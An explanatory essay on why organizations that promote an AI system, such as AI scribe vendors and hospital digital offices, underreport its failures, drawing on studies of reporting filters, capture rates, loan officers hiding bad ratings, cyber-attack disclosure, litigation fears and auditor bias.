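# Why organizations that promote an AI system underreport its failures

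## What counts as underreporting and how it is measured

Underreporting an artificial intelligence (AI) system's failures means recording or passing on fewer than occurred, or doing so late, incompletely or under a milder label. Companies, hospitals and public agencies that introduce an AI system usually also keep the record of its failures. Staff tell a manager about an error, the manager or a safety office files a report, and somebody decides whether to tell a regulator or the public. The people who make these decisions are often also responsible for the system's success, such as its sales or the share of staff who use it. It is hard to show that this stake causes underreporting, because busy people with no stake also leave failures unreported.

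An AI scribe is software that listens to a doctor and patient talking and drafts the note of the visit, which the doctor then corrects and signs. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors tried one for two months in 2024, and *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the errors found. One draft contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan. If the doctor overlooked that line and the patient took the aspirin and bled, that would be an *incident*, an event in which a system's failure caused harm or contributed to it. If the doctor deleted the line, or left it in but the patient never acted on it, the error would be a *near miss*, a failure that could have caused harm but did not.

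A *promoter* is an organization or team whose success is judged by how widely a system is sold, adopted or used. The scribe's vendor is a promoter, and so is a hospital's digital office if its director has promised the board that most doctors will be using the scribe by the end of the year. If that office also collects the error reports, it has a *dual role* because it is responsible both for the scribe's success and for reporting its failures.

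Sources define "incident" differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use it for both harms and near misses, and found no consensus definition for AI as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, also includes "near harm" events, while the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards". The choice of definition can greatly affect how much underreporting is measured. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. At that ratio, a hospital that reports its one case of harm and none of its 300 near misses has reported every incident under the narrow definition, but only about a third of one percent under the broad one. Here, "failure" covers both harms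 and near misses.

### The steps between a failure and an outsider

For a failure to be reported to an outside body, someone has to notice it, judge that the system failed, tell somebody, file a report, classify it, and send it on. Researchers who study workplace injuries call such steps filters. *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) uses them to trace American injuries from the workplace to the official statistics. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel between an AI harm and a public database.

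Errors made by AI are hard to notice. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human-factors center at the hospital group MedStar Health, described simulations in which 75% of doctors missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Those who do notice something wrong may blame a colleague or an old entry in the chart. Pennsylvania requires its hospitals to report events that harm or could harm patients, but the Patient Safety Authority, the state agency that runs the reporting system, found very few reports describing AI as a cause. Its *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) gives several possible reasons, including that staff may not know a device uses AI.

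Telling a superior about an injury or illness carries risks. Azaroff and colleagues cite a study of 98 employees at several industrial facilities, more than 85% of whom had a work-related illness or injury. Fewer than 5% had officially reported one. Some feared discipline or a reputation for complaining, and the company aimed for no reported injuries and rewarded low counts. Even when a worker tells a supervisor, the report can go unrecorded, for instance when record-keeping is a side duty of a clerk whom other departments do not keep informed.

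An organization can also leave cases out of its records by defining them too narrowly. In 1997 the US workplace safety regulator cited a plastics plant where the human resources manager had limited recordable injuries to those that required hospitalization, cost more than $200 to treat or took three doctor's appointments. Cases that are recorded must still be reported outside the organization. The *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, distinguishes three routes to an outside body: reports required by law, voluntary reports from organizations or individuals, and reports from citizens, journalists and watchdogs. A legal duty helps only with the cases its wording covers. Wei and Heim describe US states that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification rules; companies then did not report breaches in which the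 thieves had also taken the encryption key.

Losses at these steps multiply. If four in five failures survive each of the six steps, about 26% reach the outside body (0.8 to the sixth power). If one step instead lets through only one in ten, about 3% do. Users of a system control most of the early steps and their employer controls most of the later ones, so a promoter can keep outsiders from learning about failures without influencing any doctor or nurse. The failures that do get reported are also unrepresentative. Azaroff and colleagues describe filters that leave fewer and more severe cases at each level. Mengesha and colleagues expect the same of AI databases, with sudden, dramatic harms more likely to be recorded than slow, diffuse ones.

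### The capture rate

The capture rate is the share of failures that a reporting system recorded:

capture rate = failures reported ÷ failures that occurred

Take two hospital departments that use the same scribe equally often.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes drafted by the scribe | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures that occurred | 40 | 100 |
| Failures reported | 30 | 20 |
| Failures per 1,000 notes | 4 | 10 |
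| Capture rate | 75% | 20% |

Suppose hospital department A has 40 failures and reports 30 of them, while department B has 100 and reports 20. A manager who sees only the reports will think B is safer. If B then halves its failures to 50 and starts reporting 80% of them, its count doubles from 20 to 40 even though its patients are safer than before.

The number of reported failures equals the amount of use, times the failures per use, times the share of failures that get reported. Mengesha and colleagues identify the same three factors in raw AI incident counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, warns that vendors with mature disclosure programs become more visible in it, and that its counts should not be used to measure vendor risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for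 insurers, finds a similar bias in companies' own figures, because companies that spend more on detection uncover more violations.

Safety officials sometimes welcome a rising count for this reason. When reports in Pennsylvania rose 9.5% from 2023 to 2024, the director of the state's Patient Safety Authority called the increase gratifying and linked healthy reporting to a culture that puts safety first, according to Patient Safety Learning. Reports rose another 3.6% the next year, and the Patient Safety Authority (2026) suggested that year-to-year changes might reflect variations in reporting. Both interpretations are plausible, but the count would also have risen if hospitals had harmed more patients.

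Telling the difference requires the total number of failures, which the reporting organization cannot get from its own reports. If Department B remembered two failures it had forgotten to file, it would calculate a capture rate of 20 out of 22, or 91%, because the other 78 failures would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator. An independent check is a second count or measurement by someone with no stake in the result, such as a review of patient records or a repeat measurement of a factory's emissions. Estimated capture rates vary widely. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation reporting captures 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, whereas Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, found only 18 of 498 harmful events from Dutch patient records in the hospitals'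 reporting systems, or 3.6%.

A method called capture–recapture can also estimate the total number of failures from two incomplete lists. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) applied it to Sweden's national injury register and an insurer's records. Suppose a hospital's incident system holds 60 scribe failures, the vendor's help desk holds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The incident system recorded 20 of the help desk's 50, or 40%. If it recorded 40% of all failures, there were 60 ÷ 0.4 = 150 in total, and 60 of those are on neither list. The calculation assumes that appearing on one list makes a failure no more likely to appear on the other. In practice, obvious failures tend to appear on both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

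Reviewing the patient's record is a weak check on an AI scribe because the scribe drafted the record. A reviewer who finds an instruction to start aspirin has no reason to doubt that the doctor gave it. The reviewer needs a recording of the visit, or a transcript that the scribe didn't produce. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) compared notes with a transcript in an Australian trial, but the scribe system had also produced the transcript. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* relied on doctors to audit and report on their own notes, and cites the vendors' proprietary algorithms as one reason independent validation is difficult. That seems too pessimistic, because a reviewer can compare a note with a recording without knowing anything about the algorithm.

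Asking doctors about every note in a sample turns up far more problems than waiting for them to complain. The Davis doctors rated 356 notes and had some concern about 32% of them; 19 notes, or 5.3%, contained an error that they thought could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted the comments that doctors in another large US hospital system had volunteered in a scribe's app. Doctors had commented on 467 of 50,123 visits, under 1%, and 415 of the 470 doctors had left no comments at all. At the Davis rate, doctors would have had concerns about some 16,000 of those visits, which would put the capture rate at about 3%. This is only a rough guess, because the scribes may have differed, the Davis doctors were volunteers judging their own visits, and many of their concerns were trivial.

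### Why reports go missing

A doctor who deletes the aspirin line may not report the error because another patient is waiting. The Davis survey took a median of 38 seconds per note, yet most of the doctors rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, despite repeated reminders. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct errors without reporting them.

People may have nowhere suitable to report a failure. Duke Health, for example, was still adding a box to its safety form in 2026 for staff to indicate that an algorithm was involved. Other failures go unnoticed at the time, as when a doctor follows a wrong recommendation and nobody recognizes the error until much later. People also fear identification and reprisal, which Wei and Heim name as a primary reason why individuals do not report, citing evidence that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. The Bureau of Labor Statistics'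 *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* gives an overlapping list of reasons why workplace injuries go unreported: fear, ignorance of the rules, complicated definitions and disputes over responsibility.

Conflict of interest is another explanation, and it is easy to confuse with fear. A nurse may expect punishment for speaking up but have no interest in whether the scribe succeeds. If a manager's bonus depends on the scribe's adoption, the manager has an interest in its success even if nobody would punish a report. Azaroff and colleagues found this kind of incentive in injury recording, where some companies tied managers' bonuses and promotions to low injury rates.

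These explanations predict different patterns. If people lack time, they should file fewer reports on busy days and leave out trivial failures first. If there is no form for reporting failures, everyone who would have used one is affected, and adding one should raise the count. If failures are invisible, no one can report them until someone finds a better way to detect them. If people are afraid to report, anonymity should reduce that fear at least somewhat. If the cause is a conflict of interest, people who gain from the system's success should report less than others who saw the same failures.

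Comparing what people with and without a stake report about the same matter tests whether the stake affects reporting. Suppose an independent check finds 100 failures. A group with no stake reports 60 of them, and the promoter's team, with the same access, time and reporting form, reports 20. The stake accounts for the difference of 40 between the two groups, but the 40 failures that the group with no stake left out need some other explanation. If both groups had reported 20, there would be no sign that the stake mattered.

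The Dutch hospitals resemble that last case. Staff had reported 10 of the 498 harmful events, and patients had reported about as few, though they had no reason to protect the hospital. A stake in the hospital's reputation can therefore hardly explain most of the missing reports. Patients are an imperfect comparison group, however, because they often cannot tell that their care caused the harm.

AI companies report fewer of their systems' failures than outsiders do, but the reason is harder to establish. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents from public databases to the securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Outsiders had already recorded these incidents, so invisibility cannot explain the gap. But US law requires companies to disclose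 what matters to investors, which may not include harm to a stranger, so the companies and the outsiders used different definitions of a reportable incident.

A promoter can also create some of the conditions offered as rival explanations for missing reports. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting*, a trade-press article that relies on an unnamed attendee at a British conference, complains that AI scribes have no consistent button for flagging an error and suggests that vendors who sell adoption have little incentive to build one. If that is right, doctors fail to report errors because they have no form for doing so, and they have no form because of the vendor's conflict of interest. The article offers no evidence that any vendor considered such a button and rejected it. One could test the idea by comparing the forms that vendors build with those built for the same product by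 bodies that have no stake in its adoption.

The Australian trial shows how easily a comparison can fail to establish underreporting. A senior clinician on the project team introducing the scribe scored 18 of its notes, which is close to a dual role. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for the doctors' own notes of the same visits, and got 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from invented content. Yet 47% of the 43 staff who answered a survey said they had seen the scribe invent things. The project team's stake might explain the contrast, but so might the number of notes involved, because staff used the scribe in 7,499 consultations and had far more chances to see a bad note. A fair test would give the same 18 pairs of notes, with recordings of the visits, to a clinician outside the project who did not know which notes the software had written.

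## Why a team responsible for a system's success gains by staying silent

The Australian scribe trial could not show whether the project team's stake had affected its scores, because the team and the other staff had seen different notes. A bank in Argentina provides a better test because its loan officers kept the same job and gave the same kind of monthly rating throughout, while their reason to hide bad news weakened at a date they could predict. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) used the bank's internal records to follow 100 officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized businesses. The figures here come from the April 2008 working paper and may differ in detail from those in the 2010 journal article.

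### Loan officers who rated their own borrowers

Each officer recommended how much the bank should lend to a firm and also rated, every month, how likely the firm was to default. Officers could choose a rating from 1, the lowest risk, to 3, but had to give a 4 or 5 to firms already in default or foreclosure. They could expect a larger year-end bonus if their firms brought in more revenue, but their contracts did not reward accurate ratings. An officer who moved a firm from 1 to 2 was reporting that a loan they were responsible for had become more likely to default.

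The bank learns two things about the officer from such a report. The loan went bad, which suggests poor judgment in making it, and the officer noticed, which suggests skill in monitoring it. Hertzberg and colleagues built a small model of how a bank would weigh the two. Suppose that a skilled officer makes a good loan 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20%, and that a skilled officer notices trouble 60% of the time and an unskilled one 40%. The bank initially gives any officer a 50% chance of being skilled. A skilled officer will make a bad loan and notice it 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6), and an unskilled one 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4). An officer who reports a bad loan therefore has a 12 ÷ (12 + 32), or 27%, chance of being skilled. The same arithmetic gives the other figures below, if the bank assumes that officers report whatever trouble they notice.

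| What the bank has learned | Chance that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The officer reports trouble in their own loan | 27% |
| A successor reports trouble that the officer did not | 14% |
| A new officer reports trouble in an inherited loan | 60% |

Reporting bad loans hurts the officer because making good loans is stronger evidence of skill (80% against 20%) than noticing bad ones (60% against 40%). If a successor exposes the bad loans, the officer is hurt more, because he then seems to have failed at both tasks. The successor gains by speaking up and loses nothing.

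The bank's policy recommended that no officer handle a firm for more than three years. During the first two and a half years, an officer and a firm had a less than 5% chance of parting in any given month. After 33 months together, they had a 58% chance of parting within the next three months. Officers could anticipate when they would be replaced, and they knew that a successor would have no reason to protect their loans.

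Hertzberg and colleagues measured how well the ratings predicted default over the following twelve months. They controlled for other banks' ratings of the same firm in the same month, to separate changes in the officer's reporting from changes in the firm's fortunes. At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, firms rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. At the end of the second year, the two groups were equally likely to default. At the end of the third year, when a new officer was about to take over, the gap was 28 points. Ratings grew too favorable during the first two years, and officers then downgraded firms during the third.

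Most of the innocent explanations for missing reports do not fit this pattern. Officers had to enter a rating every month, so they always had a way to report. The pattern also remained after Hertzberg and colleagues accounted for how busy each officer was each month. Two other possible explanations are that firms became easier to judge in the third year or that officers examined them more closely. The researchers tested these with a second rating, which a computer calculated from financial statements, repayment history and collateral, and which the officer's opinion could not affect. The computer's ratings did not become more accurate in the third year, as they should have if the firms or the paperwork had changed. This test is a little less conclusive about the impressions that officers formed on visits, since the computer did not use them.

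The ratings also improved when the officer kept the firm, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. The change was larger where officers had expanded their lending to a firm the most, and so were more responsible for the outcome. The oldest quarter of officers, those over 38, showed no such change, perhaps because their reputations were already settled.

The bank did not share its pay records, so Hertzberg and colleagues measured career success by the number of firms an officer managed. Officers who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms. New officers who downgraded a firm in their first six months suffered no measurable loss. If the successor downgraded the firm, the previous officer's loss was two to four times as large as if that officer had downgraded it. That multiple is uncertain, because another passage of the paper puts it at four to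 five, and the paper's estimates run from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the controls and on whether career success is measured in firms or money lent. Part of the larger loss may also have been a penalty for bad lending, since officers who kept quiet may have had worse loans to hide. Most officers seem to have preferred to report in time, as downgrades were ten times as common in the six months before the likely change of officer as in the six months after it.

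### When silence pays

The bank's figures suggest a simple rule. Say that reporting a failure costs the responsible person 1 unit of career success, and that the cost is *k* units if the person stays silent and somebody else exposes the failure. Reporting costs 1 for certain. Silence costs *k* multiplied by the chance of exposure, on average. So silence is cheaper when

chance of exposure < 1 ÷ *k*

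If being exposed harms a team twice as much as reporting a failure, the team gains by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. If exposure is four times as harmful, the threshold is 25%. At the bank, the chance that a new officer would take over near the end of the third year was 58%. If the new officer always spotted a bad loan, the chance of exposure was also 58%, and reporting was the better choice in both cases. If the new officer spotted only half of bad loans, the chance of exposure was 29%, and reporting was better only if exposure was four times as harmful.

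The rule leaves out the option of waiting. An officer in the second year could say nothing, hope the firm recovered, and still report before the third year ended. This hope was reasonable, since only 37% of firms rated 2 defaulted within a year. A hospital manager who learns that an AI scribe invents instructions may similarly wait for the vendor's next version. Waiting is even more attractive to a manager who expects to change jobs before anyone finds out.

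The rule also counts only the responsible person's own gains and losses. Many people would report a dangerous error even if doing so hurt them, because they care about the patient, and some would get credit for finding it. The rule also treats each failure separately. If a team hides 20 failures, each with a 5% chance of exposure, there is a 64% chance that at least one will come out. If that one leads investigators to the other 19, the team loses more on average by staying silent than by reporting, even when exposure is only twice as harmful to it as reporting.

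AI errors can be much harder to trace than bad loans. A bad loan becomes obvious when the borrower stops paying, and the bank knows which officer rated it. Suppose a hospital's digital office knows that its AI scribe sometimes adds drugs the doctor never mentioned. The office's silence is exposed only if a patient is harmed, someone connects the harm to the note, someone works out that the scribe wrote the line and not the doctor who signed it, and someone discovers that the office knew. If, as an illustration, each of these has an even chance, the chance of all four is about 6%. Exposure would then have to hurt the office 16 times as much as reporting before silence stopped being the better choice. Each extra step lowers the chance of exposure, but a recording of the visit or a log of the scribe's output makes each step more likely.

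### What an organization loses by reporting

An organization can have the same incentive as a loan officer to stay silent. Reporting failures puts its sales at risk first, because buyers who compare published failure counts will prefer the vendor that reports fewer failures, even if it has more. Some of the benefits of a report also go to competitors. If one scribe vendor explains how its software made up a drug, its rivals can prevent the same error without losing customers.

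Adoption targets create a similar problem inside the organization. Suppose a digital office has a year-end target for the scribe and reports in October that the scribe has put invented drugs in its notes. Some doctors will stop using it, and the hospital may pause the rollout. The office then misses its target, and the benefit goes to patients who will never know they avoided an error. The target has much the same effect as the loan officers' bonuses, which grew with the revenue from their firms.

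Investors may also react badly. Cyber-attacks are a useful comparison because, like many AI errors, they are hard for outsiders to detect. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne summarize their study of attacks on publicly traded companies. Shares fell by an average of 0.72% over the month after a company promptly disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% when the company kept quiet and outsiders discovered it.

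The attacks that companies hid were more severe than the ones they disclosed, judging by the companies' own damage estimates and by an index based on the type of data and the number of records stolen. Some of the fivefold difference in losses between exposed and disclosed attacks must therefore reflect the severity of the attacks. This pattern also makes the underreporting worse, because the serious attacks were the ones companies left out.

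Amir and colleagues estimate that managers disclosed an attack once investors thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened, and kept quiet when investors were less suspicious. This falls between the 25% and 50% thresholds from the bank but doesn't confirm them, because what investors already suspect is different from the chance that they will find out. The study does support the idea that scrutiny matters, since companies with more stock analysts following them or stronger corporate governance were more likely to disclose.

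### Written records and lawsuits

Companies that hid attacks usually called them too small to matter to investors. Amir and colleagues suspect that the real reason was fear of lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. That fear can also stop a company from recording a failure at all. This does more damage than keeping the record private, because a company with a private record can still count its failures and fix them.

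Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that the risk of lawsuits discourages companies from documenting AI failures. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A plaintiff has to establish a harm to win damages, and an incident record describes one, so a careful internal account of what went wrong and why is what a plaintiff's lawyer would like to find. The companies that best understand AI failures therefore have the most reason not to document them. McGregor began work on the database in 2018 hoping that companies and governments would collect and share incidents, but he reports that this has not happened as the project hoped.

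McGregor's main example is a trial over social media addiction. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the result. The jury awarded only $6 million, and a judge refused to overturn it, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that both companies have appealed. Also in March 2026, another jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026).

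Plaintiffs used Meta's own research against it, and The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes a concern that companies will respond by doing less such research. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe a similar hypothetical trial over harmful AI advice, in which the plaintiffs obtain design discussions, test data and early drafts of safety warnings through discovery. They then tell the jury that the company knew people would trust the system and put speed to market ahead of safety.

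McGregor's account draws on years of running the database and advising researchers and governments, but it does not measure how many records companies have failed to keep. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) had already discussed a similar worry in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, the suggestion that firms check their compliance with environmental rules too rarely because they fear that others will use the findings against them. The cyber-attack study, however, found that high-tech companies, which it treated as being at the greatest risk of lawsuits, were more likely to disclose attacks. A company can be sued for hiding a problem as well as for having one, so more litigation does not always mean less reporting.

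Companies still record problems. McGregor points out that many collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on a model's flaws, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without calling anything a harm. An engineer can fix a fault from a ticket headed "medication text not in transcript". But a safety officer who searches for cases in which patients nearly took the wrong drug will not find that ticket, and neither will a regulator who asks how many incidents there were.

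McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could get more faults fixed, but it would also give much of the control over the record to people whose job is to protect the company. A dispute over Meta's research on teenagers shows how that can go wrong.

D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from October 2025, concerns four internal documents written in 2022 and 2023, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits. In two, researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers to remove findings showing that Meta knew teenage users were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. A third described the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers'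 mental health. Conversations between a company and its lawyers are normally confidential, but Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand the documents over. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had.

Meta disagreed with the ruling and denied deleting or destroying any research findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Courts have disagreed as well. A federal judge in California declined to lift the confidentiality of certain Meta research documents, according to Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026). In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals left Judge Williams's order in place because it found no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had asked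 for a reversal.

Current and former researchers from another part of Meta made similar allegations to Congress in September 2025. They said the company's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality, according to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). Both disputes are about research on social platforms, and an AI company's incident log might be treated differently. But the lawyers in the D.C. documents faced the problem McGregor describes, that an opponent could use a written finding of harm in court.

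### Reasons to report

An organization that stays silent also takes legal risks. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already require companies to report certain serious AI incidents, so hiding one can break the law. A company may also need its records to defend itself. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Documentation Paradox* (2026) argues that much of corporate law protects a company only if it can produce a good record of what it did. For example, directors accused of failing to oversee the business rely on the minutes of their meetings. A hospital accused of ignoring its scribe's errors would have little to show a court if it had avoided recording them. Legislators can further encourage reporting by protecting incident reports from use in lawsuits.

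Discovery can even make a company more careful. *The 6D effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that companies avoid putting risks in writing, but argues that a single written warning can be influential. Once an engineer has emailed a manager about a danger, the company is much more likely to lose in court if it does nothing and somebody gets hurt. That also gives a company that intends to ignore problems a reason to discourage such emails, so the effect depends on whether engineers feel free to send them.

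Reporting can also support trust in a product. McGregor tells corporate lawyers that AI products are generally getting safer through engineering work, and that incident reports are the best way to measure that improvement and support the claim. A vendor with no incident records can make the same claim but has less evidence for it. The argument works best for vendors whose products are improving, while those whose products are getting worse have more to lose from recording incidents.

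Organizations also need failure data to make repairs and to decide where a system is safe to use. The loan study provides some evidence that accurate reports are useful. As the ratings became more informative during the third year, the bank's lending to the firms rose by an estimated 41% relative to other banks' lending, because the bank could now tell good borrowers from bad ones. Similarly, if a hospital's reports showed that most of the scribe's dangerous errors involved drug instructions, the hospital could have doctors check those instructions separately and use the scribe more freely for everything else.

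The officers therefore had good reason to hide bad news that would have been useful to the bank. The bank could have changed officers more often, but a new officer has to get to know each borrower from scratch. Hertzberg and colleagues think this is probably why the bank put up with two years of increasingly unreliable ratings.

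## How supporters of a system misjudge its failures in good faith

The Argentine loan officers seem to have known that some of their ratings were too favorable, because they corrected them shortly before a successor could. But people with a stake in a system can also underreport its failures in good faith. Suppose a doctor tells a patient "you could try aspirin if it gets worse", and the AI scribe writes "start aspirin". A manager who has spent a year persuading doctors to use the scribe may see a harmless abbreviation, while someone with no stake sees an instruction the doctor never gave. If the manager decides what counts as a failure, this one goes unrecorded without anyone intending to hide it. The threat of punishment might deter managers who knowingly conceal failures, but it will have much less effect on a manager who doesn't believe a failure occurred.

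### Auditors who favor their clients

Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company hires and pays them. *The impossibility of auditor independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) argues that even honest auditors cannot be impartial under this arrangement. It cites experiments on self-serving judgment, the tendency to reach conclusions that suit one's own interests while trying to be fair. It also notes that people worry less about harming an anonymous victim than one they know. Similarly, a hospital manager knows the doctors who championed the scribe but not the patient its next error might hurt.

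Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore extended the argument in 2002, after several American accounting scandals. According to a summary by James Martin, they wrote that even slight ambiguity is enough to bias a judgment, so stricter accounting standards would probably not solve the problem.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors judge a company's accounts more favorably when they work for it. The participants were 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm, who each read five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a company had paid $200 million for a football team that was losing about $5 million a year, and had recorded $212 million of "goodwill" as an asset. Half of the auditors were told that the company had hired them to audit its accounts, and half that they worked for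 an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. They also valued the items in the accounts more favorably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

An 8-point difference is modest, but the auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias". But this experiment can't show that the bias was sincere, because the cases were hypothetical and nobody paid the auditors for accuracy. Some of them may have knowingly given the answer a client would want.

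Two further experiments made deliberate favoritism costly. For each, the researchers recruited 112 participants through newspapers and campus flyers and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same description of a fictional company. The agents first publicly advised their own side on the company's value, then privately gave the experimenter a valuation that they were told to make as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of an estimate by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors.

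| Average private valuation | Experiment on pay | Experiment on relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' agents | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Professors | $14 million | $14 million |
| Sellers' agents | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |

The agents could only lose money by slanting these private figures, yet the two sides' figures differed by several million dollars. The agents also underestimated how much their role had influenced them. In the experiment on pay, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the experiment on relationships, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were right.

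Moore and colleagues expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased, but found no significant evidence of this. Some agents got a flat $9, while others earned more if their side got a better price or if their client chose to reward them. Getting to know the client made no significant difference either. Each experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six combinations of role and condition, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect of either factor. Still, agents on a flat fee also favored their side. So if a hospital stopped tying a manager's bonus to scribe adoption, the manager might still judge the scribe generously.

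The same team ran both experiments with the same fictional company, so the results have been replicated only in a limited sense. They also have other possible explanations. The agents had just given public advice and may have wanted their private answers to match it. The reward for accuracy was only three dollars, and nobody risked a penalty for fraud. The experiments show that people can quickly adopt a side's view and fail to set it aside when asked, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a hospital.

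### Blaming users and special circumstances

A team can accept that an AI scribe's note was wrong but blame the doctor for not proofreading it, or the noise in the room, rather than the scribe. Such explanations are sometimes correct, which makes it hard for the team to notice when it relies on them too often. It may then file the missed proofreading as a training problem and the noise as a request for a better microphone, so neither error is counted as a failure of the scribe.

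Software developers also tend to blame factors outside their own control when their forecasts of a project's workload are wrong. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found this tendency to be strong in explanations they collected from employees at one company and from reports on 68 completed projects. The reasons given also varied with the respondent's role and with how the researchers collected and analyzed the data. The study doesn't establish whether staff believed these explanations or offered them to protect themselves, and outside factors may have caused some of the errors.

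Supporters may also see their project as more unusual than it is, which *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls uniqueness bias. A hospital's digital office might dismiss reports that the AI system invented drugs at another hospital because that hospital uses different templates. When the same error occurs in its own clinics, the office might then treat it as a one-off because it has discounted the earlier cases. Researchers could test for this bias by showing the same errors to the digital office and to clinicians elsewhere, without naming the hospital, and asking both groups what caused each one.

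### Commitment to earlier decisions

People find bad news harder to accept when their own decision led to it. Researchers call the tendency to stick with a struggling investment after clear negative feedback "escalation of commitment," which Doering (2018) traces to a 1976 study by the psychologist Barry Staw. A manager who told the hospital's board that the scribe was safe would have to admit a mistake to accept that it invents drugs, so it is easier to decide that the latest error was trivial.

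Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, later looked for this effect in 132 California banks over nine years. They expected banks to recognize bad loans more readily after senior executives left, because the replacements had not approved those loans. Executive turnover did predict both the money banks set aside for expected loan losses and the loans they wrote off. Losses and write-offs did not predict turnover, which counts against the possibility that the banks were firing executives whose loans had gone bad.

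The California study uses real decisions with money at stake, but it can't distinguish sincere commitment from concealment. The old executives may have believed that the loans would recover, or they may have known they wouldn't and kept quiet to protect their careers. New executives, like the successors in Argentina, also have a selfish reason to expose losses they inherited.

The Argentine bank case helps distinguish these explanations, because the officers became more candid while they still handled the loans. If they had been sincerely attached to their earlier decisions, the prospect of a successor should not have changed their minds so much. It might have changed them somewhat, since people who expect scrutiny may look at the evidence more carefully. But the timing is easier to explain if many of the officers already knew which loans were in trouble. Concealment may therefore explain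 more of the California result than Staw's theory suggests.

### Status reports in technology projects

Large technology projects usually have a manager who reports progress to executives, often as a green, yellow or red status. The manager's position resembles that of a hospital office that introduces a scribe and also reports its errors. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* separates two ways such a report can be wrong. The manager may misjudge the project's condition, which the paper calls error, or may report a better condition than the one they perceive, which it calls bias. Both occur when the manager of a red project sincerely thinks it is yellow and then reports green. The auditor studies use "bias" more broadly, to cover sincere misjudgment as well.

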